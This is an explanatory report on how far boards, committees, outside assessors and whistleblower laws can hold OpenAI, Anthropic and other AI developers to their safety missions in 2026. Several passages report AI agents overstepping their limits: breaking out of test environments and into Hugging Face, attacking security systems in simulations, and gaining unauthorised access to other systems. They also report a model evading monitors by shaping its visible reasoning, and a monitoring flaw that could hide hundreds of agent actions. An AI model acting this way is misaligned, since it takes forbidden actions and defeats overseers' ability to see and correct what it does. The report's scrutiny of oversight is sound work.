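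OpenAI did not mention its board or the SSC when it announced these pauses, so it is unclear whether directors ordered them, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. The new rules leave the most urgent decisions to the staff. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Part-time directors could not decide so quickly, but they could approve such a rule in advance and check afterwards whether the staff had followed it.

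### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than any model OpenAI had released, though it was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

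On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also judged the new safeguards sufficient, and it released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the case for releasing Astra. In a test that used tricks to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of improper hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

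Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these tests were artificial and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. A director would have had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour made up for its being harder to check, particularly since OpenAI had just gone weeks without noticing what its agents were doing.

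OpenAI also lacked an agreed standard for this decision. The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to an update due before any model reached that level. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not made the update and was improvising. The framework was 17 months old and did not reflect the SSC's power to stop a model's deployment. Without written criteria, a committee has to judge managers' safeguards largely by standards those managers propose.

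Nobody has made public what the SSC decided about Astra. OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the board in the two September announcements. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, two executives responsible for safety, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, explained the company's position to reporters. Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests the committee would normally have considered such a model before release, so the committee probably accepted Astra.

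Directors seeking profit would have favoured an early release with enough protection to avoid a scandal, which is roughly what happened. But directors devoted to the mission could also have favoured it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed might have thought it safer to let many people use Astra, especially those who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

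### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The news came one day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention. That same week, the press reported that OpenAI had paused training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns.

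Scrapping the release probably cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. More were on the way. OpenAI lost the extra sales that a better model might have brought, but it still had new models to sell.

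Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained this decision too, saying that OpenAI had an extremely high bar for models it shipped to users. The directors' role is again unknown. Paul Christiano had joined the SSC about three weeks earlier, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. He wrote at the time that developers should improve their safeguards, "including slowing development as necessary", and that the SSC's other members took the risks seriously. His presence may have made the committee stricter, but OpenAI's managers had just been through a summer of embarrassing incidents and could have reached the same decision without him.

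### Anthropic's policy change and its trustees

Anthropic's directors had a formal role in the most controversial decision, which was to drop the company's pledge to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. A rewritten policy without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

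Under the previous policy, the board had to approve any changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors approved the rewrite and the trustees at least had a chance to object. Directors chosen by the trust were still a minority, so the rewrite does not show how a board on which they held a majority would treat such a pledge.

A board interested only in profit would have dropped the pledge, because a long pause could let competitors take Anthropic's customers. Directors who feared AI might also have agreed to drop it, because if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, the world might get equally powerful models with weaker safeguards.

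These two motives would lead to different behaviour when Anthropic is well ahead. A board worried about less careful rivals should be willing to pause, since it could do so without losing the lead, while a board that only wanted to avoid pauses would always find a reason to call the lead too small. Anthropic presumably judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so outsiders would need to see how it reached that judgement to tell the two motives apart.

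In 2026, the trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful model. They could advise this but not order it. Since they have no financial stake in Anthropic, a desire for profit can hardly explain their advice. But "encouraged" could mean that the trustees persuaded reluctant managers or that they welcomed a plan the managers already had. A profit-seeking company might also prefer a limited release if misuse of the model could cause an expensive scandal.

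Anthropic has paused some work since it dropped the pledge. Not For Private Gain notes that the company's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in a test environment without proper isolation. In August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The new policy did not prevent a voluntary pause, but the company was responding to past incidents, and the board's part in the decision is unclear.

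The evidence about Meta's board is weaker still. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Even if the directors had voted for the delay, it would be hard to tell whether they had made up their own minds or deferred to Zuckerberg, because he can replace all of them.

### Mission, self-protection or management's choice?

The table compares these decisions. "Unclear" in the third column means that public evidence does not settle what the directors did.

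| Decision | Who announced or described it | What directors did | What profit alone would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two delays before May 2026 | Kolter, under oath | The SSC formally requested both | Release on time, unless faults would put off customers |
| OpenAI: cyber tests continued, June–July 2026 | The company, after the break-in | Unclear | Continue, if the danger seemed small |
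| OpenAI: training pauses, summer 2026 | The company | The SSC oversaw the incident review; its part in the pauses is unclear | A short pause to prevent another break-in |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra released | Executives | The SSC probably accepted it | Early release with enough safeguards to avoid a scandal |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Executives | Unclear | Release, unless a failure would cost more than the lost sales |
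| Anthropic: pledge to pause dropped | The company | The board presumably approved it | Drop the pledge |
| Anthropic: limited release of Mythos | Press reports of the trustees' part | Trustees reportedly encouraged it; the board's part is unclear | Wider release, unless misuse would cost more |

Directors may restrain a company because they put its mission first, or because they fear lawsuits and lost reputation. They may also just approve what managers have already chosen, whatever the managers' motives. A decision is evidence for one of these explanations over the others only if it would be considerably more likely under that explanation.

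The summer's pauses are weak evidence of anyone's motives, because almost any sensible board would have wanted one after such a public failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board devoted to its mission would pause training after a serious break-in 90% of the time, and that a board concerned only with lawsuits and reputation would do so 80% of the time. An observer who first thought the two kinds of board equally likely would, after seeing a pause, put the chance of a mission-driven board at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the observer instead saw a decision that the two kinds of board would make 60% and 20% of the time, respectively, the chance would be 75%.

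The two delays Kolter described are better evidence of a commitment to safety. The SSC requested them before the break-in, when there was much less public pressure, and OpenAI seems to have gained no publicity from them until the trial. They also count against the view that the committee only ratifies managers' choices, since it would not have needed to request delays that managers had already planned. But the evidence would be much stronger if we knew that the delays were expensive or that managers had objected to them.

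Fear of legal penalties explains some of OpenAI's conduct, but perhaps not all. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law, and with European rules. Breaking this policy can lead to penalties under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the policy omits the older framework's promise to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI slowed Astra anyway, so penalties for breaking the new policy cannot fully explain its decision. The company could still have feared other lawsuits, and California sued it in November under older laws on business practices and public nuisance.

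The decisions of June and July are harder to reconcile with a company that puts safety first. Nobody outside OpenAI was watching, and stopping the tests would have delayed some research but no product launch. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the Group, and Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency for part of his more than three years at OpenAI, gave a similar account after leaving. He says the company fixes problems only after they appear.

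These criticisms fit the missed warnings well, but even a greedy company would have wanted to avoid the break-in, so staff who understood the danger would have had strong commercial reasons to stop the tests. Their failure to do so may therefore be better evidence of how poorly OpenAI understood its own agents than of its motives. Bonta's allegations are still unproven and concern the company's conduct as a whole. To judge the directors, a court would also need to know what the SSC had asked to hear about and what managers told it.

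The committee may soon be able to rely less on managers for such information. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can report directly to the SSC, its members can compare their findings with those of managers. If assessors and managers disagreed about a profitable model, the committee's decision would be better evidence of its priorities than any of the pauses in 2026.

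## Can outsiders tell whether a board is independent?

Outsiders can look up how many shares each of Anthropic's directors owns. They know much less about what OpenAI's directors own, and neither company publishes how its directors vote. Several outside organisations now examine AI developers' safety policies and models, but their work reveals little about whether a board would overrule the company's managers.

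### What an outsider would need to know

Shareholdings are the easiest facts to collect, but directors can also depend on a company through business deals, friendships and the hope of reappointment. An outsider would need to know about those ties, who judged each director independent, and by what standard. A list of recusals would show whether directors withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and votes and minutes would show what they did on the board. An outsider would also need to know what staff, money and access to information the board has.

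The table shows how much of this was public in December 2026.

| What an outsider needs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' holdings | Partly published: Altman's emerged in court, but most others' did not | Published in the prospectus |
| Ties to the company | Partly published: its website profiles some directors' firms as customers | Partly published: large deals with insiders, but not friendships |
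| Who judged directors independent, and how | Partly published: the Group's board, under a general standard | Partly published: the board, under Nasdaq's rules |
| Recusals | Partly published: Altman described his in court; the conflict policy is secret | Secret, apart from the general policy on deals with insiders |
| Staff and budget for oversight | Secret | Partly published: the trustees' pay, but little about their staff |
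| Access to information | Partly published: formal rights, but not what managers told directors | Partly published: some rights to notice; the trust agreement is secret |
| Votes and minutes | Secret, apart from evidence in court | Secret |

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's directors comes from Musk's lawsuit, which is an unreliable form of disclosure. His lawyers asked about the interests that helped their case, and nobody has to update the answers. If Altman bought a stake in another supplier, OpenAI would have no obvious duty to tell the public.

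There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. Minutes about a flaw in an unreleased model could help hackers, and directors might speak less freely if they expected to read their words in the press. These arguments do not apply to a list of directors' holdings, and they are weak reasons not to publish vote counts a year after the vote. China already requires listed companies to publish how their independent directors vote.

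### The annual report that OpenAI owes the public

Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. The Not For Private Gain coalition had asked that the report cover eight topics. The table shows what the public had learned about each from other sources.

| Request | What was public by December 2026 |
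|---|---|
| 1. Which decisions count as "safety and security" | The agreements' general wording, but not the contract that gives the SSC its approval right |
| 2. How and when the SSC used its authority | Two formal requests for delays, without dates or reasons |
| 3. What resources the SSC receives | No figures |
| 4. How the SSC learned of safety incidents | Nothing about the escapes before the Hugging Face break-in |
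| 5. How directors manage their duties to both boards | A second Foundation-only director, but no examples of conflicts |
| 6. How OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project and help it | The promise itself, which is still in the Charter on its website |
| 7. Whether a listing would weaken the Foundation's control | No confirmation either way |
| 8. How the Group judges directors' independence | A general standard, but not how the board applied it |

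Some of these requests would be easy to meet. OpenAI could meet most of the first by publishing a few clauses of a contract. For the second, Not For Private Gain also asks for the board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, and asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The third is for specific numbers that the public can follow from year to year. The fourth is more delicate, because a full account of an incident might reveal weaknesses that OpenAI has not yet fixed.

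The restructuring agreements do not list these eight topics, so OpenAI could probably comply with a report that focuses on the Foundation's grants. Not For Private Gain predicts that grants will feature prominently because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss the charity's giving than any other part of its work.

The coalition's review of the agreements shows how little outsiders can verify. In September, the coalition examined 20 commitments and found clear compliance with only five. Four of these, including keeping the headquarters in California and leaving the Charter online, are fairly easy to check from outside. For the fifth, the SSC's power to hold back models, the coalition relied on Kolter's testimony. Although it is a critic of the restructuring, the coalition presumed that OpenAI had complied with another eight because it saw no sign of a breach.

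The Foundation must also file an annual tax return, Form 990, which anyone may inspect. It gives the number of independent directors, their pay and certain deals with insiders, but not how directors voted or what they knew.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, according to Gioino, and made the document public before its shares began trading in November. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, but it could already have filed a draft, because American rules let a company keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

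A prospectus must disclose directors' shareholdings and pay, and describe deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest. It must also name the directors whom the board considers independent and describe the kinds of relationship the board took into account. Anthropic will have to repeat most of this information each year in a proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. Its directors must also report their trades in its shares, usually within two business days.

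If OpenAI had been a listed company, these rules would have required it to disclose some of Altman's conflicts, but perhaps not all. It would have had to disclose a large deal with Helion, because Altman owns about a third of that company. It might not have had to disclose the Reddit deal, because the rules usually exempt an interest that consists only of a stake below 10% in the other company. Altman's Reddit shares were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but they amounted to less than 10% of the company.

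Proxy statements give the number of board meetings and name any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of them, but they do not include votes or minutes. Outsiders learn of dissent mainly when a director resigns over it, because a listed company must report within four business days that a director has left over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board before the listing, so this rule probably did not apply to him.

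Shareholders can sometimes see more than the public. Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can ask to inspect board minutes, the papers that directors received and the questionnaires in which they declare their ties. The company can insist that the shareholder keep these records confidential. For example, an investor who learned from them that Anthropic's directors never question a release might be unable to tell anyone outside a courtroom.

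When a company lists its shares, the public learns more about its directors' ties. But listing can also make the board's independence harder to challenge in court, because Delaware's heightened presumption then protects directors whom the board itself has found independent.

The prospect of a listing may also put pressure on the safeguards. Fried, the Harvard professor who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure put investors off, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

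### Ratings of safety frameworks

Several organisations rate AI developers' safety practices. The most detailed study of developers' written policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores twelve companies' frameworks, which set out how each company handles catastrophic risks, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion, so readers can check any of the 780 scores.

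Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for its risk officer and 0% for its audits, while another scores 0% and 60%. If both criteria have equal weight, the companies average 40% and 30%, but a company that adopted both better practices would score 70%. Across the actual criteria, the ceiling was 54%.

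The gap was widest for governance, which covers board oversight, audits and who makes decisions. The median company scored 20%, against a ceiling of 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues suggest governance is easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can copy established practice from other industries.

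They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. This makes it hard to hold directors to a promise, since a board that declines to pause can say it considered doing so.

These scores measure what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice. A company could score well for describing a board committee even if the committee never objects to anything. A score could also be too low. Someone who rated only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would miss the SSC's power to stop a release, which the document leaves out. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

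### Assessors inside OpenAI

The four organisations whose assessments OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 have narrow assignments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors themselves describe them:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
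- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** analyses models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is examining the board. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments either.

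Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who work on site and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

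The complete findings go to the SSC, so the committee has at least one source of information besides OpenAI's managers. The SSC can also hear disputes about access and redactions, which could give the public a rare look at how it behaves. If Transluce reported that managers had refused to give it some documents until the SSC made them, outsiders would have evidence of independence that shareholdings cannot provide.

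Apollo accepted similar terms. According to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

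These terms are better than those of a trial that METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August. The evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

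The November arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised in September, when he said that assessors would have "employee-like access". Transluce says that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

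Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. Any company would want some control over who handles its most valuable secrets, and CNA notes that AI developers fear evaluators could take those secrets to rivals. The more serious problem is that limits on access can stop an assessor from reaching a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think this could happen to Apollo.

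Assessors can have conflicts of interest much like those of directors. Transluce hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027 and needs OpenAI's agreement, just as a director may need a chairman's support for another term. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce can also publish OpenAI's refusals, which is probably a stronger protection because it lets an assessor show that it asked for more than it received.

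### Audits and the White House accord

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

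The board committee is the part most relevant to directors' independence, but its value would vary greatly between companies. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee already has a chair who does not sit on the board of OpenAI Group. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can replace every director, so a committee of directors would have little protection if it opposed him.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's recent dismissals of safety staff show the danger of this approach. Supporters can point out that OpenAI brought in assessors within seven weeks, though no law required it to. But the company chose which assessors to admit and how much to show them, and the accord gives outsiders no way to demand more.

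Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers, which has the advantage that a company cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. How much outsiders can learn about a board from an audit depends on who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can read board papers, and how much of the result is published. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the company's safety policy could find no fault with a company whose directors approve everything management proposes.

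### What a voting record could prove

Suppose an independent board rejects 10% of the proposals it votes on, and a captured board, one that follows its managers, rejects 1%. An outsider who thinks a board is equally likely to be either kind then sees the results of ten of its votes.

| Record | Chance if independent | Chance if captured | Resulting probability of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten approvals | 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% | 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% | 34.9 / (34.9 + 90.4) = 28% |
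| Nine approvals, one refusal | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 38.7% | 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 9.1% | 38.7 / (38.7 + 9.1) = 81% |

The independent board is ten times as likely as the captured board to refuse, while the captured board is only 1.1 times as likely as the independent one to approve. It therefore takes about 24 approvals to offset the evidence of independence from one refusal.

The result depends heavily on the invented refusal rates. The Israeli boards whose minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read refused fewer than 1% of proposals outright, and there is no reason to think that managers had captured all of them. If an independent board refuses 2% of proposals, ten approvals lower the probability of independence only to 47%.

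Withdrawn proposals can make the test useless. Suppose managers plan to bring 100 proposals to the independent board, which would refuse ten, but they learn of its doubts beforehand and withdraw nine of those ten. The board then votes on 91 proposals and refuses one. It has still stopped ten bad proposals, but its refusal rate is 1.1%, almost the same as the captured board's. Ten approvals would now leave the probability that the board is independent at about 50%, and even nine approvals and a refusal would raise it only to 52%.

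Outsiders also see only the models that a company releases, not the ones its directors turned down. Any active board will eventually approve ten releases, so seeing ten approvals doesn't help an outsider tell an independent board from a captured one. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company that also chooses which refusals to reveal can make a captured board look strict. Even a board with only a 1% chance of refusing each proposal has a 63% chance of refusing at least one in 100, which the company could then publicize.

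The two delays that Kolter described are hard to interpret for this reason. If each counts as a refusal and the original rates of 10% and 1% apply, two delays in 20 SSC reviews would raise the probability of independence from 50% to about 95%. Two in 50 would barely change it, and two in 200 would point strongly toward capture. Kolter also said that the committee's questions had delayed other models "many" times, but those delays resemble withdrawn proposals and would not appear in a count of votes.

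OpenAI could make such a test much more useful without revealing anything about its technology. Each year it could publish how many models and training runs its Safety and Security Committee reviewed, how many the committee approved, delayed or refused, and the number that managers withdrew or changed after the committee raised questions. Anthropic could do the same for its safety and risk committee. Outsiders would still not know how serious each case was, so an assessor with access to the minutes would need to confirm that the refusals were not trivial.

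## Can whistleblowers, critics and public authorities hold AI leaders to account?

Since 2024, publicity has made OpenAI stop gagging its former employees, and two attorneys general have kept its charity in control of the business. But by December 2026, no court had ruled on whether an AI developer's directors had put the organization's mission first. Nearly all the cases concern OpenAI, partly because it has a charity, which gives state authorities a reason to intervene that they lack at Google or Meta.

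Employees are best placed to raise an alarm because they see test results and internal warnings that outsiders cannot. Those who do so risk their jobs and often much of their wealth.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity so he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He had quit because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near.

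The news site Vox obtained the agreements and published them that month. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their vested shares. The publicity almost certainly caused the change, because OpenAI had shown no sign of dropping the terms before the article.

In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, alleging that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

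Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without retaliation. They asked AI developers for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and no punishment for employees who go public after other channels have failed.

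The signatories wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. This criticism applies to both OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust.

Five senators wrote to Altman the following month, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. They asked whether OpenAI protected employees who raised concerns, as it required its suppliers to do. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The policy met some of the open letter's requests, but it did not give employees a right to publish confidential information if managers ignored their concerns.

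Anthropic similarly promised, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. A company can change such a policy at any time, so legal protection gives employees more security than a promise does.

### What the law protects

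SB 53, California's AI safety law, has protected some whistleblowers at developers of the largest models since January 2026. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify, but an accountant who discovered that managers had spent the safety budget on advertising probably would not.

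To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53, for example by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

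Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, ask a judge for an early order to stop the retaliation, and recover legal fees if they win. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to a public body or a superior. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that may be legal.

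SB 53 also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report concerns anonymously. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report and share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), would presumably see them too.

Quarterly reporting can leave directors unaware of a problem for months. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents that later broke into Hugging Face had been exchanging messages since 12 May 2026. If an employee had reported this anonymously that day, just after the directors received their quarterly batch of reports, the directors might not have learned of it until August, a month after the break-in.

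Warnings that employees give their managers may not reach the directors. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that cites this exchange, which The New York Times first reported. SB 53 can protect people who give such warnings, but it does not require managers to act on them.

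The European Union protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, shareholders, directors and former staff as well as employees. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted tool for reporting breaches anonymously in any official EU language. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but a European court might be unable to protect them from an American employer.

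In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who tell a superior, a regulator or Congress about a legal violation or a substantial danger to public safety. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. As of December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

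### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff called three safety employees to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later, the company fired all three in separate meetings held at the same time. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account.

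Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped promote a petition to slow AI development.

OpenAI suspected a leak after the news site The Information reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, of passing on secrets, and found that some of the three had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear. All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denied being the source.

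The employees say that OpenAI gave them different reasons for the dismissals:

- **Korbak** was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.
- **Balesni** was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
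- **Wang** was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI has publicly defended the dismissals but given few details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and several breaches of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI later told the Journal that it did not allow work conversations on Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem, so it has given no specific public reason for dismissing her.

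On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC and two other oversight groups. They asked OpenAI to bring in the outside assessors it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set clear rules for employees who work with outside organisations. They wrote that they had followed the norms of the time, and that if people could suddenly lose their jobs for normal conduct, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed.

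OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not say what the breach was. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors. The SSC, to which the letter was addressed, does not appear to have replied publicly.

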